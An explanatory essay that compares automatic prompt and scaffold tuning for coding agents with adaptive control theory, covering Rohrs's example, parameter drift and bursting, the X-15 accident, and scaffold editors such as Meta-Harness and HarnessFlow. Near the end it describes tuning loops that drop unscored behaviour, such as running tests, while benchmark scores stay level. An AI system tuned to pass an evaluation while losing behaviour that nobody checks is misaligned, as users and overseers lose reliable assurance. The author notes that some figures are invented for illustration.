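The equation fits a target length fairly well because length is a number, and the team can tell from the measured excess which way to move it and roughly how far. It also fits other numerical settings, such as a time limit or a search budget, if the team can measure their effects in the same way. Even for these settings, it fails when errors are large. If the table's last row continued, the eleventh revision would call for reports of −120 words. Real lengths and pass rates have limits, so an unstable loop would swing back and forth between bad settings.

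γ has no definite value for most wording changes. Melcer and colleagues point out that the step size is undefined in the textual gradient analogy. They compared the usual sequence of three gradient-like requests with a single request to write a better prompt. The three-request procedure did significantly better on only one of three sets of questions, and only when the tuner accepted every new prompt without checking it on held-out questions.

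Scores in prompt tuning can also swing widely without any delay. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum*, tuned prompts for algebra problems, basing each revision on the current prompt's answers to five problems. In one run, the prompt from the 56th revision scored over 20 percentage points higher on the validation problems than the prompt from the 24th. Batches of ten gave somewhat smoother progress. Since d was 0, stale scores cannot explain the swings. The small batches and the randomness of the rewriting are more likely causes.

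*STEVE* (2026) reports another problem, which the equation does not describe. Performance got worse over repeated rounds of tuning on hard examples alone. The paper attributes this to overfitting, in which the prompt came to fit those examples at the expense of others. Smaller corrections might slow the overfitting, but the equation does not give a correction size below which it would stop.

### Sudden changes

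Slow adaptation is safer in the equations above, but it leaves a long period of poor performance after a jump. Suppose an update to the language model makes the reports 80 words longer overnight. With d = 0, the team needs 22 weekly revisions to bring the excess below 8 words if γ = 0.1, but only four if γ = 0.5. At the slower rate, the team could be catching up for much of the time that model version is in use.

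The faster team also reacts more to noise. If random variation gives the measured average length a standard deviation of 20 words, the true average ends up with a standard deviation of about 5 words at γ = 0.1 and 12 words at γ = 0.5. A new language model can also change γ itself, because it may respond more strongly to the same instruction. A team with d = 2 and γ = 0.5 is below the limit of 0.618, but a 25% stronger response would raise γ to 0.625 and make the loop unstable. The team therefore knows least about how large a correction is safe right after a model change, when it has the most reason to adapt quickly.

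*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied retuning after such a jump. When prompts tuned on GPT-3.5-turbo were moved to GPT-4o, they initially beat the default prompts on all five reasoning tasks, by 1.0 to 3.4 percentage points. Fifteen rounds of automatic tuning based on GPT-4o's failures then raised accuracy on two tasks and lowered it on three. On questions about a table of penguins, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.3%. Tuning from the default prompt gave a better final result than tuning from the old prompt on four of the five tasks, although the difference was statistically significant on only two. Davari and colleagues attribute this to early corrections that overwrote useful instructions in the old prompt, which the tuner then had to rediscover.

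## What happens when the controller's model leaves out part of the system?

By 1980, several groups had proved that certain adaptive rules were stable at any adaptation gain, which seemed to solve the problem with the MIT rule. But the proofs assumed that the identified model had the right form. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) simulated a simple plant that broke this assumption, and the loop went unstable. They concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the rules they had examined. Their fuller report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), corrected errors in the simulations and softened the verdict slightly, from instability "will set in" to instability "can result". A journal version followed in 1985.

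### The assumption behind the proofs

A plant's transfer function is a ratio of two polynomials in s. Its *relative degree* is the denominator's degree minus the numerator's, so 2/(s + 1) has relative degree 1. Relative degree matters because it affects how far the output lags behind the input. When the input to a stable linear plant is a sine wave, the output settles into a delayed sine wave of the same frequency. The lag is measured in degrees, with 360° for a full cycle. For 2/(s + 1), it approaches 90° at high frequencies but never reaches it. Two more stages of lag raise the relative degree to 3 and let the total lag approach 270°. At some frequency the lag is 180°, and the output falls when the input rises.

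The proofs assume that the designer knows the relative degree. The designer can then arrange the loop so that the lag between an adjustment and its effect on the error never exceeds 90°, a property called *positive realness*. This assumption fails in real plants because motors, sensors and flexible parts add small lags at high frequencies, where engineers know least about the plant. Rohrs and colleagues wrote that "it is futile to try to model unmodeled dynamics", and a more detailed identified model only moves the problem to higher frequencies.

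### The simulated plant

The plant in the simulations has the transfer function

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The designer's identified model includes only the first factor. An engineer would normally leave out the second factor because it settles about 15 times faster than the first and barely affects slow signals, but the second factor raises the system's relative degree from 1 to 3.

The reference model is 3/(s + 3), and the controller applies u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where r is the command and y the measured output. If the plant really were 2/(s + 1), the gains k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1 would match the reference model exactly. With e again standing for the plant's output minus the reference output, the adaptive rule is

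dk_r/dt = −g·e·r  and  dk_y/dt = −g·e·y

with g = 1. The runs start from k_r = 1.14 and k_y = −0.65, which give a stable loop.

In the identified model, a more negative k_y makes the response faster and never makes it unstable. But for the full plant with the gains held fixed, the Routh test requires 31 × 259 to be larger than 229 − 458·k_y, so the loop goes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

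| Command | Disturbance in the measured output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | Stable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | k_y drifts until the loop fails |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Output settles for a long time, then k_y drifts until the loop fails |

### Feedback that changes sign

The first run fails because the loop has a lag of 180° at 16.1 radians per second. The command contains a sine wave at that frequency, so the output and the error do too. The adaptive rule multiplies the error by the command and by the output. The product of two sine waves of the same frequency generally has a nonzero average, and integrating that average makes the gains grow in proportion to time. The controller multiplies the growing gains by the command and the output, which sends a growing sine wave into the plant. The 180°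 lag inverts this wave, so it adds to the error it should cancel, and the larger error makes the gains change faster.

At this frequency, only about 6% of the wave's amplitude gets through to the output, so the loop stays under control until the adaptive part amplifies the error about 16 times. Rohrs and colleagues prove that the amplification has no upper limit, a property they call infinite gain. If the error and the signals that multiply it contain a steady sine wave of the same frequency, the adaptive part's output can grow for as long as the wave lasts. Once the amplification passes the threshold of about 16, all the signals grow very quickly.

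At 8 radians per second the lag is 133°, and the loop stayed stable even with a slightly larger sine wave in the command.

### An error that adaptation cannot remove

The loop fails in another way when the command is constant at 2.0 and the disturbance is 0.5 sin 8t. No choice of gains can remove the ripple, n, from the measured output, so n appears in both e and y, and the rule for k_y contains the term −n². For a ripple of amplitude A, this term averages −A²/2, which pushes k_y steadily downwards for as long as the disturbance lasts.

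The measured output shows what looks like a steady ripple until the loop is close to failure. For a constant command, the average output is correct whenever k_r = 0.5 − k_y, which holds for (k_r, k_y) pairs as different as (1.5, −1), (5.5, −5) and (17.5, −17). As k_y falls, k_r rises to keep the average output near 2.

Rohrs and colleagues find that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the ripple remaining in the output. A ripple a tenth as large would still destabilise the loop, but it would take about 100 times as long. They also tried an omitted part with less damping, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The gains drifted more slowly, but the loop failed after roughly the same time because it could withstand less drift. With that plant, a loop with fixed gains becomes unstable at a k_y of about −4.4.

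### The replies of Åström and Anderson

Åström, in papers from 1983 and 1984, and Anderson, in his later review, objected to the explanation of these failures. Positive realness is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable. The run at 8 radians per second was stable, for example, though its lag of 133° is well over the 90° that positive realness allows. Infinite gain in one part of a loop does not prove instability either, since a plain integrator also has infinite gain and most industrial controllers include one.

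Åström used averaging to find where the gains come to rest. According to Altın and Barton's summary of his analysis in *Rohrs' Example Revisited*, a constant command excites the loop so poorly that the resting points form a line instead of a single point, and the gains can drift along this line out of the stable region. On this account, the runs with constant commands show bursts caused by poor excitation. A command that varied enough, at frequencies where the identified model is accurate, would give the gains a single resting point, which a small disturbance would only shift.

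The run at 16.1 radians per second has a varying command, but most of its energy lies where the identified model is wrong. The true plant's equation gives the gains that would match the reference model at any one frequency:

| Frequency of the command (radians per second) | k_r | k_y |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.70 | −1.20 |
| 8 | 1.28 | −5.11 |
| 16.1 | 0 | −17.03 |

For slow commands, these gains are close to the ideal values of 1.5 and −1. At 16.1 radians per second they are on the edge of instability, so fitting the command better brings the loop closer to failure. The gains for 8 radians per second are stable, but even they would turn a constant command of 2 into an output of about 0.46. Altın and Barton quote a "common-sense rule" from Åström's 1985 commentary against fitting a model to bad data.

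Åström and Anderson have the better explanation, which also accounts for the stable run. The general verdict against adaptive control was too strong. Altın and Barton regard parameter drift in ordinary adaptive feedback as solved by later changes to the rules, such as dead zones and leakage, though they consider it hard to control how fast such a loop responds. The finding about the proofs still holds. They guaranteed stability for an idealised plant, and a small, realistic omission from the model was enough to void that guarantee while the output still looked normal.

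### Learning between trials

Prompt revision resembles *iterative learning control* more than it resembles an autopilot. Engineers use iterative learning control for machines that repeat one task, such as a robot arm that traces the same path all day. Every trial starts from the same state, and the controller uses the errors from earlier trials to improve the next one. Similarly, the coding agent attempts the same 200 tasks each Monday with a revised prompt.

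A simplified learning rule shows how leaving out part of the system can do damage. Suppose the controller adds each trial's error to the next trial's input. If the plant multiplies a slow component of the input by 0.5, each revision halves that part of the error. If it multiplies a faster component by −0.5, because of a 180° lag, each revision makes that part 1.5 times as large. Let the slow part of the error start at 100 and the fast part at 1. Their total falls from 101 to about 11 over the first five revisions, then rises and passes its starting value at the twelfth.

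Altın and Barton found the same pattern in an adaptive scheme applied to Rohrs's plant. Their controller repeats a five-second task and stores its gains for every instant. On the next trial, it starts from the stored gains and adds a correction based on the new error. The error kept shrinking over many trials when the simulated plant had no dynamics missing from the controller's model. When those dynamics were included and the command was 0.3 + 2 sin 4t, the error shrank for two trials and then grew. By the eighth trial it was larger than at the start, and the simulation broke down on the ninth.

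For a constant command of 1.0, the error fell for three trials and then grew, even though the ordinary adaptive controller already tracked that command well. Repeated learning acted to remove the brief error at the start of each trial, when the output has to catch up with the command. That required a faster response, which included frequencies where the identified model was wrong.

Smaller signals delayed the failure. With a command of 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.01 sin 8t, the error decreased slightly for about 25 trials before growing. When Altın and Barton changed the disturbance to 0.1 sin 4t, which is ten times as large but slower, the error was still falling after 100 trials. A long run of improvements is therefore weak evidence that the next revision will be safe.

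These are simulations of one scheme on one plant. The scheme applies every correction, whatever the result, whereas the coding agent's editor keeps a change only if the score doesn't drop. In the simplified example, an editor who could measure the total error exactly would stop after the fifth revision. An editor whose scores vary by several tasks between runs might not notice for some time that the error had started rising.

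### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive controller called the MH-96, which did not use the kind of rules that Rohrs and colleagues studied. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 monitored its own control signal for oscillation at around 0.5 cycles per second. It raised its feedback gains while there was little oscillation and lowered them when there was too much. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the two aircraft with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

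High gains left little margin for anything the design had omitted. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* lists structural resonance and limits on the speed of the actuators, which move the control surfaces, among the problems engineers met before the first flight. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that in flight the system often drove the actuators to their speed limit and produced *limit cycles*, or self-sustaining oscillations.

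On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, describes the sequence. One minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an on-board experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The aircraft slowly yawed off its heading, and almost three minutes after the arcing began, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that swung the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26° per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

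Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the flight in a simulation. They represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the MH-96 oscillated. They conclude that the failure moved the aircraft's dynamics too far from those the controller was designed for. But the 80% figure is an assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking before the spin or Adams's recovery from it. A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight safely, but its design explicitly allowed for the kind of failure the simulation imposed. In a later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky write only that the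 interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

NASA reopened the case to settle remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Barshi and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on that review, attribute the accident to a much wider range of causes than the simulation covers. Management had not required environmental tests of the experiment that arced. Neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control warned Adams that he might have control problems and false data. Ground controllers told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could probably have survived if ground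 control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

They still attribute the last step to the adaptive controller, because the loads from its limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew the MH-96 tended to oscillate near maximum gain. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to manual control, but the evidence suggests he forgot under an extremely heavy workload.

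The NASA account explains the causes better because it does not assume an 80% failure and it covers the people as well as the controller. By that account, the accident is a poor example of the slow drift in Rohrs's simulations. The crash does show how an adaptive controller can work well on dozens of flights and then make an emergency worse when a fault takes the plant outside the conditions the controller's designers had considered. NASA (2015) reports that the adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket addressed the shortcomings found in the X-15 analysis.

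### What a scaffold editor's picture leaves out

The comparison with prompts is an analogy, since a prompt has no frequency response and the condition on k_y has no counterpart for a system prompt. But an editor's diagnosis of why the coding agent fails leaves out far more than Rohrs's identified model did, and some of the omissions could cause a correction to have the opposite of its intended effect.

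The editor's model of the system can leave out how edits interact. Suppose the editor tells the agent to run all the project's tests before finishing, and a few weeks later limits it to 40 tool calls per task to save money. Both edits pass the evaluation suite, where most tasks are short. On longer jobs for real users, the agent runs out of calls before it reaches the tests. An editor who sees only that the tests did not run may conclude that the instruction was too weak, and tell the agent to test after every change. This makes the problem worse, because the agent uses up its calls even sooner.

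Effects that appear many steps later are also easy to miss. If the agent keeps notes on each repository, an instruction to write shorter notes may save time on every task this week but cause mistakes next month, when the agent needs a detail it left out. A test suite that starts each task from a clean copy cannot detect this. A suite of uninterrupted tasks would also miss the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning after an idle hour.

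Editing the prompt may also be unable to remove some errors. If five of the 200 tasks have faulty checks that reject correct answers, an editor who adds an instruction for every failure will keep lengthening the prompt without fixing those checks. Unlike Rohrs's controller, which could respond to its ripple only by changing two numbers, the editor can read the records of the failed runs, find the faulty checks and repair them.

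## Why do well-behaved adaptive systems drift and then burst?

Early users of adaptive controllers reported that a loop would run well for about a week, break into oscillation, and then recover without repair. Annaswamy and Fradkov cite papers on such bursts from as early as 1977. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) explains the bursts by showing that several widely known estimation algorithms can burst when their inputs do not vary enough.

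### Persistent excitation as a formula

Let φ(k) be the list of signals that multiply the adjustable values at step k. These signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that, in every window of T steps,

Σ φ(k)φ(k)ᵀ ≥ α·I

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality is shorthand for a condition on every direction in which the adjustable values could move. For any direction w of length 1, the sum of (w·φ(k))² over the window must be at least α. In words, any possible change to the adjustable values has to make a measurable difference within every window. A single step gives information about only one direction, so a controller with several adjustable values needs signals that change from step to step. The same T and α also have to work forever, which means that a varied test signal on the first day is not enough.

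Without disturbances, the estimates converge to their true values if and only if there is persistent excitation. Good tracking does not require persistent excitation, which Annaswamy and Fradkov count as an advantage because the controller is safe before it has learned the plant. Problems start when the system lacks persistent excitation and is also subject to disturbances.

### A line of perfect settings

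Anderson's example, as Annaswamy and Fradkov present it, has a plant with one equation and a controller with two adjustable values:

y(k+1) = a·y(k) + b·u(k)

u(k) = −θ1·y(k) + θ2·y*

Here y is the output and y* is its target. Take a = 0.5, b = 1 and y* = 1. The two equations combine into

y(k+1) = (0.5 − θ1)·y(k) + θ2

If the output settles, it settles at θ2/(0.5 + θ1). This equals 1 whenever θ2 = θ1 + 0.5, so every pair on that line holds the output exactly on target. But each step multiplies any deviation from the target by 0.5 − θ1, so the loop is stable only for θ1 between −0.5 and 1.5.

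The formula for persistent excitation shows why the data cannot distinguish these pairs. The signals that multiply θ1 and θ2 are −y and y*, which are −1 and 1 when the output is on target. Raising both values by 0.1 changes the controller's command by −0.1 + 0.1 = 0, so the formula's sum in that direction is zero, however long the window.

The table compares five pairs on the line. The last column gives the standard deviation of the output when each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

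| θ1 | θ2 | Multiplier | Steps to shrink a deviation tenfold | Spread of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 22 | 2.29 |
| 1.49 | 1.99 | −0.99 | 230 | 7.09 |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | −1.1 | Never | Grows without limit |

The average output is 1 in each of the first four rows, so an engineer who checks only the average gets no warning. An engineer who also checks the spread gets a warning, but late, because the spread has risen by only 15% halfway from the best setting to the edge of stability.

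### Drift, burst and recovery

The adaptive rule changes θ1 and θ2 only when the output misses its target. Noise constantly causes small misses, and each one moves the pair slightly. The rule corrects moves off the line because they shift the average output away from 1. Moves along the line can add up, since they leave the average output at 1 and so create no error that would reverse them. Their direction depends on the disturbance and the rule, but suppose that θ1 rises.

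The system's behavior changes little until θ1 passes 1.5. At 1.6, a deviation of 0.01 changes sign and grows by 10% at every step, so it exceeds 1 after 49 steps. This looks like a sudden failure after a week of good control.

The oscillation then produces the missing data. If the output alternates between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, the sum in the least informative direction over two steps is about δ² when δ is small. It is 0.0001 for δ = 0.01 and 0.76 for δ = 1, over 7,000 times as large. The errors now depend on where the pair lies along the line, and the rule moves θ1 back into the stable range. The oscillation dies away, the output returns to 1, and drifting resumes. The pair generally settles at a different point on the line each time, so the next quiet period may be longer or shorter.

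Indirect controllers can burst for a related reason. Hovd and Bitmead, in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*, simulated an identifier for the plant y(k+1) = −a·y(k) + b·u(k), with a = b = 0.7 and a constant input. With a constant input, the identifier can determine only the ratio of the settled output to the input, b/(1 + a), which is about 0.41. The estimates of a and b quickly reached values that gave the right ratio, and noise then moved them along the line of values that give the same ratio.

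Suppose the estimates on that line reached a = −0.98 and b = 0.008. A controller that divides by the estimate of b would respond to a change of target with about 85 times the correct input. In Hovd and Bitmead's account, bursting starts when the estimates approach a point like this, where the input has almost no effect in the identified model. The controller then makes violent corrections, which happen to produce informative data, so the estimates recover.

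### Drift that reduces the error

A constant, nonzero target is persistently exciting for a controller with only one adjustable value. España and Praly (1993), in *On the Global Dynamics of Adaptive Systems*, show that such a controller can still burst if the target is small compared with the disturbance. Their plant has a constant disturbance d, which might come from a misaligned actuator:

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + u(t) + d

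The controller applies u(t) = −θ·y(t) + r, where r is the target. Let p = θ − a, the error in θ. Then y(t+1) = −p·y(t) + r + d, and with θ held fixed the loop is stable for p between −1 and 1. With an adaptation gain of 1, the adaptive rule is

p(t+1) = p(t) + y(t)·(y(t+1) − r)/(1 + y(t)²)

Suppose the target is zero and d is small. While p changes slowly, the output stays near d/(1 + p). Under the rule, p then rises by about d²/(1 + p)² per step, so it takes about 7/(3d²) steps to go from 0 to 1. That is roughly 230 steps for d = 0.1 and 23,000 for d = 0.01.

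Over those steps, the output error falls from d to d/2. The rule works as intended, since stronger feedback reduces the effect of a constant disturbance. An engineer who judged the controller by its error would see steady improvement until the loop became unstable.

Once p exceeds 1, the output starts to oscillate, and a large swing quickly corrects p. If p is 1.2, d is 0.1 and the output reaches 3, the rule cuts p to 0.15 in one step. España and Praly note that the feature of the rule that keeps the signals from growing without limit also returns the loop to the start of the cycle.

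For small disturbances, they distinguish three cases:

- If r/d is greater than 1, the loop does not burst, and the output probably settles at its target from any starting point.
- If r/d is between 0 and 1, the loop may burst for a time. España and Praly conjecture that it then approaches a steady alternation between two values.
- If r/d is between −1 and 0, bursts or other oscillations persist, and from some starting points θ grows without limit.

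The threshold is 1 because the rule comes to rest where the output equals r. At that point p = d/r, so the multiplier −p is −d/r. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives an example of nearly the same loop with a = 1.5, a target of 1 and a disturbance of 0.9. The output settles exactly on target, but θ settles at 2.4 instead of 1.5, which makes the multiplier −0.9, close to the edge of stability.

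Åström also shows that bursts can occur without slow drift. Sensor noise enters the adaptive rule and makes the controller's settings fluctuate. A simplified version is

dx = (−dt + dw1)·x + dw2

where w1 and w2 are independent random walks whose variances grow at rates r11 and r22. The first makes the strength of the feedback fluctuate, and the second pushes the output around directly. In the long run, the probability density of x is proportional to

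(1 + x²·r11/r22)^(−1−1/r11)

With r11 = 1, x is within 0.44 standard deviations of its mean half the time, compared with 0.67 for a normal distribution. But it is more than five standard deviations away about 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.00006% for a normal distribution. The output is steadier than a normal distribution would predict most of the time, but far more prone to extreme values. The exact figures depend on the type of noise, and Åström finds significant differences between idealised white noise and noise with a limited range of frequencies.

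### How much excitation is enough?

Narendra and Annaswamy (1986), in *Robust adaptive control in the presence of bounded disturbances*, derived a sufficient level of excitation for a controller that follows a reference model. Suppose the plant is linear, the controller can measure its full state, and the disturbance never exceeds v_max. Let ε0 be the level of excitation in the reference model's state x_m. This means that every window of length T0 contains, for each direction, a stretch over which the integral of x_m in that direction, divided by T0, is at least ε0 in size. All signals then stay bounded if

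ε0 > k0·v_max

The constant k0 depends on the reference model. For the one-state model dx_m/dt = −c·x_m + r, k0 is 1/c. A constant disturbance of size v_max would move this model's output by v_max/c, so the reference signal has to move the output by more than that. With c = 3 and disturbances of up to 0.6, the excitation level has to exceed 0.2.

Narendra and Annaswamy also proved a partial converse. For some of these systems and some disturbances, there is a reference signal that makes the controller's gain drift towards minus infinity, as k_y did in two of Rohrs's runs. Weak excitation can therefore cause failure, but doesn't always.

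The guarantee does not cover unmodeled dynamics, whose effects grow with the signals and so have no fixed limit. Anderson and others published a similar result for that harder problem in 1986, but it holds only near the intended operating point. Engineers also need to know v_max to apply the condition, and a bounded signal can still include large bursts.

### Why a better estimator is not enough

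Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, argues that bursts are caused by the objective of fitting the data as closely as possible, which many algorithms share. A cleverer estimation algorithm with the same objective may therefore not prevent them.

A small disturbance can make one plant look exactly like another. Suppose an algorithm has to learn θ in y = θ·w + d, where w is a known input and the disturbance d stays within ±0.1. The true θ is 1, but the engineer knows only that it lies between 0 and 5. Let w vary between −0.025 and 0.025, and let d happen to equal 4w. Then d stays within its limit and y = 5w, which is what a plant with θ = 5 would produce with no disturbance. Any algorithm that would find the correct θ from undisturbed data must therefore converge to 5 here. If w then rises to 1, the prediction is wrong by about 4. This error is the burst, and it recurs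 each time the sequence is repeated.

Reducing the limit on d to 0.001 does not help, because an input of 0.00025 then has the same effect. Tsakalis proves that the worst burst depends on the size of the later input and the range of values that the engineer cannot rule out, and that it does not shrink to zero with the disturbance. The proof assumes that the algorithm converges on clean, varied data, takes time to adjust, and keeps its estimates within the known range. An algorithm can escape this result only by breaking one of these assumptions, for example by ignoring small errors.

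The same failure can also occur without a disturbance. If w is zero, y is zero whatever the value of θ, so the true θ can move across its whole range without affecting the data. Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to this movement. The error appears when the input returns, and ignoring small errors no longer guarantees that this error will be small.

These are worst cases, since random noise would rarely stay proportional to the input for long enough to mislead an algorithm in this way. Unmodeled dynamics are a more plausible cause because their effects depend on the input, and Tsakalis shows they can produce the same bursts. For complete control loops, Tsakalis gives a simulated example instead of a theorem. The reference signal alternated between 85 time units at a low level and 15 at a high one. In the low phase, the disturbance opposed the output much as friction would, and the controller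 adapted to a gain that pushed the output further in the direction it was already going. When the disturbance vanished, this gain left the loop unstable, and the output burst at the start of each high phase.

*MHE under parametric uncertainty* (2023) reports similar behaviour in a newer kind of estimator, which fits the plant's state and parameters to a sliding window of recent data. The parameter estimate diverged while the input was very small compared with the noise. Whenever the input returned to 1, the state estimate worsened.

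### Surplus parameters and scarce information

The designer of Anderson's controller could remove the line of perfect settings by fixing θ1 at 0.5 and adapting only θ2. The constant target would then determine θ2, and the rule would correct any movement of θ2 away from 1. But the controller would lose some of its ability to adapt, because with b = 1, a fixed θ1 of 0.5 gives a stable loop only for plants with a between −0.5 and 1.5.

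Each adjustable value beyond the number the signals can determine adds another direction for drift. A constant signal determines one value, and Hovd and Bitmead give the standard rule that m sine waves determine up to 2m. In their second simulation, the plant had five unknown parameters, but the reference signal contained two sine waves, enough to determine only four. The estimates drifted over two million steps. Tracking looked much the same as in a run with a modified adaptation rule that prevented the drift, so the drift again didn't show in performance.

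Good control makes the shortage of information worse. In Anderson's example, the information about position along the line is roughly proportional to δ², where δ is the variation in the output, so halving δ leaves about a quarter as much information. A 1993 paper co-written by Anthony Michel describes the same trade-off in self-tuning controllers, where greater precision means less learning. España and Praly note that a regulator normally works with both its target, r, and its disturbance, d, close to zero. A tiny change in either can then alter r/d enough to make a steady loop burst.

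*Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression* demonstrates the problem on real equipment. In the experiment, an adaptive controller suppressed vibration in a cantilever beam, which is fixed at one end. Once the vibration was small, the measurements contained little information, but the controller kept adapting. Its settings drifted and the suppression gradually got worse. When the researchers froze the settings after a period of good performance, the suppression stayed good, which suggests that the continued adaptation had caused the decline.

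Feldbaum described the underlying conflict in 1960 and called it *dual control*. A controller's actions have to keep the plant steady and also probe it for information. Annaswamy and Fradkov write that too much emphasis on either task can spoil the other, and that finding the right mixture remains a huge challenge.

### A nearly saturated evaluation suite

Prompts can be tied in much the same way as the settings in Anderson's example. Suppose the coding agent now passes 196 of its 200 tasks, a score it might reach with many different prompts. One of these prompts tells the agent to run the project's tests before it finishes. The editor deletes that line to save tokens, and the score stays the same because the current language model runs the tests anyway. The two prompts stay tied until a model change ends that behaviour. The agent might then pass 190 tasks with the line and only 150 without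 it.

Edits can also weaken untested instructions, such as those on database changes. If each weekly edit has a 5% chance of doing so, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 edits will.

These numbers are invented, and the comparison is only an analogy. Anderson's adaptive rule responds only to error, whereas an editor can keep an instruction for good reasons even if deleting it would not affect the score. Recovery also differs, because a burst in Anderson's loop automatically produces the data that correct the settings. An agent's failure on a customer's work helps correct the prompt only if someone reports it to the editor or adds a similar task to the suite.

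## Do prompts and agent memories tuned in a loop show the same failures?

An automatic editor can revise a prompt about 60 times in a few hours, more than an engineer who revises it weekly would in a year. Researchers who run such editors usually keep the language model fixed, which rules out a provider's change as the cause of any failure. In the clearest cases, tuned scaffolds lost behaviour that nobody was scoring. None of those cases shows the full cycle of slow drift, burst and recovery, and most have a simpler explanation.

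### How an automatic editor works

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, describe an editor that starts from a few existing scaffolds. It runs each of them on a group of tasks called the search set, and saves the code, the scores and the traces (records of every prompt, tool call and output) in a folder. Each round then has four steps:

1. A coding agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, searches the folder for reasons why earlier scaffolds failed.
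2. The agent writes one or more new scaffolds, which can be small edits or complete rewrites.
3. A program checks that each new scaffold has a valid interface and scores it on the search set.
4. The program saves the code, score and traces, even if the score went down.

A typical run takes 20 rounds. At the end, the researchers test the best scaffolds on held-out tasks, which the coding agent never sees.

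The traces were the most useful part of the folder. On text classification, the median new scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read traces, but only 34.9% when it had scores and summaries, and 34.6% when it had scores but no summaries. In control terms, the traces make the scheme more indirect, because the agent can diagnose a failure before trying to fix it. In one run, two early scaffolds changed the program's structure and also used a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than their predecessors. The agent suspected the prompt, which they shared, and tested the structural changes separately. It then switched to a safer change that only added to the existing scaffold, and the result was the best scaffold of the run. The adaptive rule in Rohrs's simulations could not have inferred a shared cause from two failures.

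GEPA, a prompt editor from 2025, works on a smaller scale. A language model reads records of attempts made with a prompt, describes what went wrong and proposes a new prompt. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that do well on different problems instead of a single best one.

Both editors keep old versions, so a bad revision need not affect the next one. Rohrs's controller changed its gains continuously and kept no record of earlier ones, so it could not return to gains that had worked.

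### Gains on held-out tasks

*HarnessFlow* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also saves every version, but uses a formula to choose which one to revise next. The formula gives 65% of its weight to high scores and 35% to scaffolds with few revisions so far. With GPT-5.4-mini as the fixed language model and 15 revisions per benchmark, the average held-out score on six benchmarks rose from 58.6% to 69.5%. Meta-Harness reached 65.5% with the same number of revisions. On three of the benchmarks, the formula averaged 79.3%, compared with 73.9% for choosing by score alone, so giving some weight to less-revised scaffolds seems to have helped.

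For two benchmarks, it is possible to compare the gain on the tasks used for tuning with the gain on held-out tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Tuning | 67.60% | 79.20% | 11.60 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Held-out | 67.10% | 75.40% | 8.30 |
| TAU2-bench (customer service) | Tuning | 59.35% | 81.30% | 21.95 |
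| TAU2-bench (customer service) | Held-out | 63.98% | 81.83% | 17.85 |

About 72% of the gain carried over on SWE-bench Verified and 81% on TAU2-bench. Overfitting may explain the shortfall, but with about 100 tuning tasks per benchmark, it could also come from chance differences between the two groups of tasks.

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, compared the editors themselves. They had five language models, each in three different coding programs, revise scaffolds for four kinds of task. With three runs of every combination, this made 180 runs. The editors saw detailed results on development tasks, but only the total score on a second group, the validation tasks. The researchers measured the held-out gain as a share of the room for improvement:

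g = (final score − starting score)/(1 − starting score)

On questions about office documents, the starting scaffold scored 34.1%. The best combination had an average g of 0.67, which corresponds to a final score of about 78%.

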